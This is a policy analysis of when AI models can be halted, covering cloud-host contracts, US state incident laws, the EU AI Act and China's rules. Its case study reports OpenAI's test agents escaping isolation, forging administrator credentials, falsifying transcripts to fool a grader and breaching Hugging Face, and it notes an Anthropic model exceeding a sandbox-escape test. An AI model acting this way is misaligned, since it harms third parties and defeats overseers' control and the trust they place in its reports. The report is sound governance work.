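Even with a clear criterion, a host still has to find out whether a customer has met it. How much the host can see depends mainly on what it sells. If it runs the model and the customer sends prompts, it can scan the prompts and answers. If the customer rents machines and runs its own model on them, the host sees much less. It sees least with "bare metal" service, which OpenAI rents from CoreWeave, because the customer gets whole physical machines and controls nearly all the software on them.

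| Contract | What the host may look at |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, AI services | May run automated classifiers to detect violations of its rules |
| Google, generative AI services | Uses automated tools to detect abuse, and may log prompts to review a possible violation |
| Google, cloud services generally | May review a customer's applications and data when investigating a possible violation |
| AWS, customer agreement | No access to customer content except to maintain or provide the service, or to comply with the law |
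| CoreWeave, contract with OpenAI | No access to customer data except to meet a legal demand, after written notice to OpenAI |

CoreWeave's standard *Terms of Service* (2022) allow it to read whatever it reasonably believes necessary to enforce its terms or protect the public's safety. CoreWeave gave up that right in its contract with OpenAI. It may collect statistics on its own performance, such as uptime, error rates and how much of its capacity is in use, provided that nobody could work out OpenAI's data from them. The usage figures would look much the same whether ten thousand chips running at 95 percent of capacity were training a model to find software flaws or to translate novels.

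Hosts can detect familiar kinds of abuse more easily than dangerous capabilities. Google lists stolen credentials, cryptocurrency mining, malware and phishing as examples of misuse it handles. Hosts can recognize these from network traffic, computer use or victims' complaints. A dangerous capability leaves no such trace until somebody uses it, and the test results that would reveal it belong to the developer. So a host may be unable to judge whether a frontier model meets its own criterion for a "security risk" unless the developer shares those results.

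### Hosts that are also developers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all build frontier models and host other companies' models. Each has a safety framework, but these frameworks do little to fill the gap in the customer terms because they are mainly about the companies' own models. Amazon's covers models that Amazon develops, and Microsoft's and Google DeepMind's center on the models those companies build. The promises companies made at Seoul were also about developing and deploying "their" frontier models. Someone could argue that a cloud company deploys a rival's model when it sells access to it, but none of the three has clearly accepted that responsibility.

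Amazon can therefore apply two different criteria to models in the same data center. If its own Nova model reached a critical capability threshold, its framework would call for safeguards before deployment. If Anthropic's Claude, which AWS also offers, reached the same threshold, Amazon's published commitments would leave the decision to Anthropic, unless Anthropic had broken its contract.

Cloud companies that also develop AI models have an advantage as hosts because they employ people who can interpret a dangerous-capability test. They also have a reason to be careful about suspending a competing developer, since they would gain customers for their own models and the competitor would probably point this out in court.

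### How hosts have used their discretion

A cloud host can suspend a customer quickly, as AWS did with Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. Some Parler users posted calls for violence before and after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. AWS said it had been reporting such posts to Parler for weeks. On January 9 it told Parler that it would suspend the account the following night because Parler couldn't effectively identify and remove content that incited violence. Parler went offline and took about a month to return with another host.

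Parler sued, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore service. She found that a separate clause allowed AWS to act immediately, and that Parler hadn't denied violating the agreement. Parler also alleged that AWS was favoring Twitter, another customer, but the judge found very little evidence of this. AWS's current agreement still includes both the 30-day period and the clause allowing immediate action.

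Microsoft took longer and acted more narrowly in 2025. In August, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25, after several weeks of review, company president Brad Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft continued to provide Israel with other services, including cybersecurity.

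Smith said Microsoft had reviewed its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and not the ministry's content. Those records supported parts of the reporting. An earlier review in May had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, though Microsoft acknowledged limits on what it could see. The decisive information in September came from journalists. The Guardian reported that by then the unit had moved the data elsewhere and was planning to use AWS, so the halt may have disrupted its work less than the announcement suggested.

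The Grok episode of January 2026 is more directly about halting a model, and it involved a different kind of host. Users of the social network X had been asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images. xAI runs much of its own computing, so the hosts with the most obvious power over Grok were Apple and Google, which distribute the X and Grok apps.

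xAI changed its product under its own rules and outside pressure. On January 9 it limited image generation in Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers, which reduced access without removing the capability. Five days later X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Both steps were partial halts of one feature, and the chatbot itself kept running.

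Apple and Google could have used their existing app store rules to remove X and Grok. Apple bans overtly sexual material, and Google bans apps that distribute sexual content without the subject's consent. Three US senators asked both companies to remove the apps until xAI fixed the problem, but the apps stayed in the stores. Removal would have been a blunt remedy, because it would have stopped new downloads of a whole social network while leaving the image tool available on the web and on phones that already had the apps.

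Regulators responded very differently to the same evidence. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on January 10 and 11 under their rules for online services, and restored access within weeks, after receiving assurances about new safeguards. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act on January 12. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing illegal images, and the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms. These authorities were acting on harmful images that anyone could see, and none of them needed to show that Grok had crossed a capability threshold.

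In all three cases the evidence was public or came from outside the host, so the host's limited visibility was less of an obstacle. A frontier model that became dangerous during private testing would leave no posts or pictures as evidence. The cases therefore show that hosts can act when they choose to, but they are weak evidence that hosts would notice such a model in time.

### The case for narrow clauses

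Hosts have good reasons not to judge models, the first of which is neutrality. A company that rents computers to thousands of businesses would become a kind of private regulator if it decided which lawful research was too dangerous, and customers would have little recourse against a mistake. Even people who approved of AWS's decision to suspend Parler might not want it to make a hundred similar decisions every year.

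Confidentiality is a stronger objection to letting hosts inspect models. A developer's weights and test results are among its most valuable secrets, and three of the biggest hosts sell competing models. If Google could inspect any model on its cloud whenever it suspected a dangerous capability, a rival developer would have a strong reason to use another host. Giving inspectors access would also create another way to steal the weights.

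Suspending a large developer's account could also shut down software in hospitals, banks and government offices that have nothing to do with the suspected danger. Microsoft tells customers to design their applications so that an interruption won't endanger people, but some will have done this badly or not at all.

These objections count heavily against a clause that would have hosts inspect models and judge their capabilities, but much less against one that lets a host respond to an attack. CoreWeave wouldn't need to read OpenAI's data to confirm that CoreWeave's own machines were sending hostile traffic to someone else's network. It also wouldn't need to be neutral about that traffic, since its standard policy already forbids unauthorized access to other people's systems.

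The size of the response could depend on the incident. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues point out in *AI Kill Switches* that blocking an internet address or cutting off access to the model may be enough to stop a malicious user of a commercial service. Stopping an AI agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures and more coordination. In that case the developer can't ask for a suspension, because it doesn't know one is needed.

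Under its 2025 contract, CoreWeave could warn OpenAI about such an attack, but it couldn't suspend the service to stop it unless OpenAI asked or a binding order required it. A right to isolate only the machines involved for a few hours, with immediate notice to the customer, would close most of that gap. CoreWeave could agree in advance to pay for the computing time OpenAI would lose in a false alarm.

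## What enacted laws count as an incident or an unacceptable risk

CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI's service on only a few grounds, including a binding demand from a regulator, so it matters which laws let a regulator make one. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the largest AI models, but these laws mostly require reports. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and lets authorities remove a system or model from the EU market.

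### Critical safety incidents

The three state laws share a definition of a critical safety incident, which developers have to report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, lists four kinds:

- Someone gets unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
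- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

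These conditions leave out some very large harms. If criminals used a model in 2,000 separate frauds that cost $1 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but probably no single incident would come near the limit. If a hacker closely supervised a model throughout an attack that did $5 billion of damage, the attack might not count either, because the cyberattack clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. The law also excludes falls in a company's share price and risks from information the public could already find elsewhere in much the same form.

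Bodily injury is a far lower threshold, since one broken arm would meet it. But a developer wouldn't have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody got hurt, even though the thief could go on using the model for years.

Deception is the vaguest of the four kinds. Arnold and Llerena found it unclear whether deception covered the July breach of Hugging Face. The law doesn't define "deceptive techniques" or "loss of control". A model that copied itself to an outside server would presumably be out of control, but informed readers could disagree about one that kept running for ten minutes after being told to stop.

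According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, amendments to the California bill meant to address opponents' concerns limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. Requiring harm before an incident counts delays reports, but it makes the rule easier to apply, because a hospital record can show that someone was hurt, while experts might argue for months over whether a model was out of control.

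SB 53's whistleblower protections use a second, wider definition of an incident. Under it, theft of weights counts even if it leads only to property damage, and the model can be smaller than a frontier model. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't widen what their employer must report.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any needed updates to the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer by January 1, 2027, and every year after. The law doesn't require it to review the definition of an incident.

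### Deadlines and what follows a report

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline runs from | Discovery of the incident | A finding that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief that one did | Facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
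| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Only California's law is in force so far. New York's text comes from the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced an earlier version of the RAISE Act. The Illinois governor signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

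When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. Suppose a developer has good reason on June 1 to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and confirms it on June 20. New York and Illinois would require a report by June 4. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on June 20, and report it as late as July 5.

All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer sends this report to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

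An ordinary report can be very short, but it must include the date, a plain description and the reasons the event qualifies. The states' reporting systems also have a place to record whether the incident involved internal use of the model, but the laws don't require the developer to disclose whether the model is still running. State officials must review the report and may pass it to other authorities, but none of the three laws allows them to order a halt in response.

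An official who wanted to halt an AI system would have to use another law, as California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did when he ordered xAI to stop producing illegal images. Mission Local reports that Bonta has also announced an investigation into the July breach. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations that followed in November aren't yet law.

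Besides reporting incidents, large developers must, every three months or on another schedule, send states a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could warn officials before any harm occurs, but the laws set no minimum standard for the assessments. As Arnold and Llerena point out, a company that only has to report the assessments it carries out has a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously.

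Every company that trains a frontier model must report critical safety incidents, but the fines for not reporting them apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with less revenue could train a frontier model with investors' money and break the reporting rule without facing a fine under these laws.

### The ban New York removed

New York passed a halting criterion and then removed it before it took effect. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

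When Hochul signed the bill, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She later signed amendments that brought the law into line with California's and removed the ban. Her objection arguably applies to the ban, since "unreasonable" sets no level of risk, but legislators could have fixed that by defining the word.

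From January 2027, New York and Illinois will forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement, which lists the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The statement doesn't have to cover what the model can do. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the minimum revenue that makes a developer "large". Neither law expressly lets officials shut down the model of a company that hasn't filed.

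### A developer's own framework as law

The state laws affect halting mainly by making large developers comply with their own safety frameworks. SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. A developer that violates its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can bring the case.

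SB 53 doesn't set the thresholds or require a developer to promise a halt, so the legal duty can be no clearer than the developer's framework. Suppose one company promises to withdraw a model if more than 1 in 1,000 attacks get past its filters, and a test finds that 3 in 1,000 do. If the company leaves the model running, the attorney general can prove a violation from the test record. Suppose a second company gets the same result but has promised to withdraw a model if its safeguards don't "sufficiently" reduce the risk. The attorney general would then have to show that the company misjudged what was sufficient. The first company's promise is more useful but carries more legal risk, so every developer has a reason to prefer the second company's wording.

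The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex involved uncertain evidence as well as ambiguous wording. OpenAI treated the model as High for cyber risk although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but concluded from proxy tests and expert judgment that the model lacked it. Each decision may have been reasonable, but OpenAI assumed the worst only about cyber risk, and its conclusion about autonomy spared it the extra safeguards.

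To win a case, the attorney general would probably have to show either that OpenAI had misread its own framework or that the model was more autonomous than the tests suggested. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, the group that made the allegation, told Nolan that SB 53 requires little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

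SB 53 forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception does not cover breaches of the framework itself, so a company that honestly misread its framework might not be liable for misleading the public but could still be fined for the breach.

There's a reasonable case for letting companies choose their own thresholds. Legislators would struggle to write a good test for an ability that nobody could measure a year earlier, and a bad test might stay in the law for years. New York and Illinois also let companies choose, but impose further requirements. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, and its new office can add publication requirements by regulation. Illinois will require large developers to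 have an independent audit every year from 2028. The audits should make it harder for a developer to ignore its framework, but auditors can only check a company against the promises it chose to make.

### Three tests in the EU's AI Act

"Unacceptable risk" is the usual label for the practices that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans. The Act separately defines "serious incident", a term that applies both to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and to the most capable general-purpose models.

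Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans practices including social scoring, scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The bans took effect in February 2025, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the bans depend on how someone uses the system, and only a few require significant harm. An employer who installs cameras to detect bored workers therefore breaks the law even if nobody is harmed. Article 5 doesn't ban a model merely because it could help design a pathogen.

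A serious incident is an event or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This threshold is much lower than the American one for catastrophic risk. A single death is enough, and a hiring system that illegally rejected women could qualify without physically hurting anyone.

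Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing or recalling the product if nothing else would remove a serious risk. A report in the EU can therefore lead directly to a halt, which the American state laws don't provide for.

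This reporting duty has little practical effect for now. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The same agreement added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, a problem that Grok drew wide attention to in January.

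The delay doesn't cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to do large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure. Article 55 requires the developer to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Developers have had this duty since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. One difficulty is that the Act defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI system, but the duty falls on the developer of a model, which may be only one component of another company's system.

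### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Signing is voluntary and gives developers a recognized way to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Under that chapter, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. For each systemic risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. It must also decide which level of risk is acceptable and leave a safety margin for error. For example, if the limit were a 5 percent success rate for attacks, a model that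 tested at 4 percent, plus or minus two points, would be too close to the limit.

As under the Seoul commitments, the developer chooses the tiers and judges whether a model's risk is acceptable. But here signatories must also give the AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model, so an outside authority can compare the company's decision with its evidence.

The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident:

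- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The five-day rule covers thefts of weights that hurt nobody, which developers don't have to report under SB 53.

### European powers to restrict or withdraw

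The Act gives national authorities and the Commission separate powers to halt AI. Under Article 79, if a national authority finds that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and breaks the Act, it must give the company at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall the system. If the company doesn't act in time, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system. Article 82 also lets an authority demand measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

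For general-purpose models, Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can instead ask for safeguards if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal sets no threshold for harm or capability, so a developer would find it hard to predict when the Commission might use it.

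These powers also apply mainly to the European market. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it's doubtful that the Commission could use Article 93 to stop a training run or a private test. A signatory's promise under the code covers development and internal use, but the signatory decides whether to stop.

### China's rule on unlawful content

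Article 14 of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, requires a provider that discovers unlawful content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through steps such as further training, and report it to the authorities. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service.

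In China, a single unlawful answer requires the provider to stop that content, but not to shut down the whole model. The duty depends on whether content is legal, not whether it is dangerous. Unlawful content includes material that incites subversion of state power, so a harmless answer about politics could trigger the duty. As in the EU, a model may not be covered before release, because the measures don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China.

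### Which provisions can compel a halt

| Provision | Quantity | Level | Judge | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws: critical safety incident | Harm done, or deception by a model | One bodily injury; more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion; or materially greater catastrophic risk | Developer, with state review | Report only | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
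| State laws: breach of own framework | Whatever the framework measures | Set by the developer | Attorney general, then a court | Fine; a halt only if the framework promises one | Set by the developer |
| New York and Illinois: disclosure statement | Paperwork filed | A current statement | State office | Ban on operating without one, backed by daily fines | Before operating, from January 2027 |
| EU Article 5: banned practices | Type of use | Any banned use; a few require significant harm | National authorities | Halt of that use | Immediate |
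| EU Article 73: high-risk systems | Harm done | From one death or serious harm to one person's health | Provider, then national authority | Report, which can lead to withdrawal or recall | 2 to 15 days to report, then 7 days for the authority to act |
| EU Article 55 and the code: incidents involving general-purpose models | Harm done or a serious security breach | From one death, or theft of weights | Developer | Report only | 2 to 15 days under the code |
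| EU code: risk acceptance | Capability and estimated risk | Set by the developer | Developer, with AI Office oversight | Halt of development, sale or use if no other measure makes the risk acceptable | Before going ahead |
| EU Articles 79 and 82: AI systems | Risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | No number | National authority | Can compel a halt | At most 15 working days under Article 79 |
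| EU Article 93: general-purpose models | Compliance and systemic risk | "Necessary and appropriate" | Commission | Can compel a halt, backed by fines | Set by the Commission |
| China Article 14: unlawful content | Legality of content | One unlawful output | Provider, then regulators | Halt of that content and a report; regulators can suspend the service | "Promptly" |

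## The 2026 agent incidents tested against each criterion

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their AI agents had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems. The best documented incident is the July breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI shut down a family of research models because of it, but California officials didn't consider it reportable.

### The breach of Hugging Face

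The breach began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It had also tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

The isolation failed. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they improvised inside one of OpenAI's software services. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the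 agents involved ran on a research prototype OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

The agents were trying to cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the specified way. They had worked out how to produce the hidden data by other means, but they believed an automated grader would check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about that grader. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the attack did not help them.

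The agents reached the internet on July 8. On July 10 they found login credentials for Hugging Face exposed online, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into the company's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, through a monitoring system that uses AI to pick out real threats, and cut off the agents' access on July 13. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, announced that the company had repaired the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement, but didn't yet know whose agents had attacked it. On July 19 a security alert flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's staff connected it to the announcement the next day, and the company disclosed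 this publicly on July 21.

Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own systems but could not stop the agents, which spent the next six days working their way into OpenAI's research network. The attack on Hugging Face was already slowing when the company cut off access, because many of the agents' runs had ended early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish why those runs ended.

There is good outside evidence about how the agents behaved, although Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI systems for much of their analysis. There is much less about how OpenAI responded, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to exclude the company's safeguards and handling of the incident from the investigation. The record of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided therefore comes mostly from the company itself.

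### The state laws: was it a critical safety incident?

No injuries are known, so the breach could count as a critical safety incident only under the deception criterion. California's law is the only one of the three state laws in force. It requires that the model deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the breach met all of these conditions.

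When they wrote, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The August investigation found that the agents had. About 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. In every case the investigators saw, the falsification was meant to fool the automated grader, not a human. It's debatable whether this counts as deception "against the frontier developer". The grader would have been OpenAI's, and a false transcript would also mislead a human reader, but the falsifications were small trials aimed at passing a test.

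The agents also forged administrator credentials for an OpenAI system. This may be a stronger case of deception, because forging credentials is a deceptive way to get past a developer's controls whatever the motive. One agent was also plainly deceptive toward Hugging Face when it gave a harmless-sounding description to a malicious change it proposed to the company's code, but that wouldn't count because the definition covers only deception of the developer.

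KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the exclusion for tests as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. By contrast, a researcher asked an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a sealed-off test system and send a message. The law would presumably exclude that escape, because the researcher had asked for it. But KQED reports that Mythos then went further and found a way to the wider internet, and informed readers could disagree about whether the test was designed to elicit that.

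The exclusion also wouldn't cover what happened at OpenAI before July. In May, agents in training runs used the message board and gained internet access while working on tasks unrelated to hacking, such as filling in a spreadsheet.

Arnold and Llerena think the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. The breach caused no physical injuries and limited financial loss, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Better hacking ability makes a model potentially more harmful, but so do most improvements. An official arguing that the requirement was met could quote OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in which the company calls the breach a "warning shot" and accepts that today's models could cause loss-of-control incidents. The definition also sets no baseline, so it's unclear whether the risk must exceed the developer's previous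 estimate or the risk other models already pose.

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, decided that the law didn't apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

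This is a reasonable defense of a narrow rule. Hugging Face had already told the police and the public, and a separate California law requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. But Hugging Face couldn't report which model had attacked it or why, because it didn't know. Snow also spoke 16 days before the evidence of falsified transcripts came out. That evidence strengthens the case for deception, though it does little to show catastrophic risk.

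The narrow rule probably made little difference to what the public learned this time, because OpenAI volunteered far more than the date and short description that the law requires. It would matter more with a developer that preferred to keep quiet. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

### The EU: a report that may not have been owed

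OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable under the AI Act but warn that future incidents may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to this case.

The argument that OpenAI owed a report is based partly on the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. The agents also took private data and credentials, which might count as serious harm to property or, if the data was personal, a breach of EU privacy obligations.

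The main argument against applying the Act is that it generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the prototype behind most of the attack was never going on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but it powered only about one in twenty of the agents and was running without its usual safeguards. On a strict reading, the Act might therefore cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which played the smaller part in the attack, but not the prototype behind most of it.

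A company in doubt can file a report, and the Commission has made clear that doing so isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But OpenAI didn't always file one. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report on a more recently discovered security incident, known as RubyGems, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, but acknowledges that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it.

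Informal contact may give officials much of what they need, but it lets the company choose what to share. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Citing Euronews, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned the Hugging Face breach and an incident at Anthropic. The office had judged the documents that the companies volunteered to be insufficient.

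The office may have sent these requests well before October. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Even if it sent them that day, OpenAI had shut down the models involved a month earlier, so the requests can't have caused the halt. They might still help the Commission decide whether to restrict a model later.

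### What OpenAI's framework required and what OpenAI halted

OpenAI had several chances to halt the activity before Hugging Face was attacked. The table draws on OpenAI's two August accounts, and some details of the July pause come from Wijk and colleagues.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff had found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access | The warning didn't reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
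| June 27 | An alert led responders to agents that were probing the internal network and using the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test run "was not required" |
| July 5–7 | Agents had taken administrator control of a software service, which then crashed | Paused some evaluations, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 19–20 | Agents had broken into a research cluster, and the evidence pointed to Hugging Face | Stopped ExploitGym and cut off most internet access from the test environment |
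| July 23–25 | The prototype had driven most of the attack | Shut down the prototype's model family, locked away its weights and stopped training of the prototype and models derived from it |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework didn't clearly require any of these halts. Its thresholds concern what a model can do, and none covers a model that has escaped from a test. In a July 28 update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it would review the incident under the framework once its investigation was complete. By then it had already shut down the prototype without waiting for that review.

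The advice of June 27 is the closest thing in the record to a refusal to halt. Responders knew that agents were using the message board and probing the network, and they let the run continue. But the problem looked like an internal security matter at the time, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI doesn't describe the responders as applying a written test for when to stop. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, told Mission Local that OpenAI seemed to have "continued business as usual" despite red flags. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

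OpenAI is now writing the kind of criterion that its on-call staff lacked. It plans to define which behaviors staff must escalate, how severe each is, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is also building tools to stop all tests of a given type at once, and to end a test automatically if on-call staff don't respond to an alert. This would extend the rule that staff must pause an activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes.

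OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would have left ample time for a 30-minute rule to work. However, OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from this incident, so they may do less well against new kinds of behavior.

### What the hosts did

There is no known public record of OpenAI's cloud hosts deciding either to suspend the company's service or to leave it running. The hosts may not have known anything was wrong, since even OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the breach until a week after Hugging Face had cut them off.

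A host's right to act would have depended on its contract. The attack would fairly clearly have been a "security risk" to a third party under AWS's standard terms, but CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI gave CoreWeave no right to suspend the service on that ground.

Modal, a cloud company that rents out computing power, was also involved, though not as OpenAI's host. The agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal and used it as a base for the attack. Modal confirmed that its own platform had remained secure. If Modal had suspended that customer for hostile traffic, it would have slowed the attack but shut down one of the victims. A host that acts on dangerous traffic may therefore stop the wrong party, which is a good reason to isolate the affected machines briefly before suspending an account.

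### Whether the pattern repeats at Anthropic and Meta

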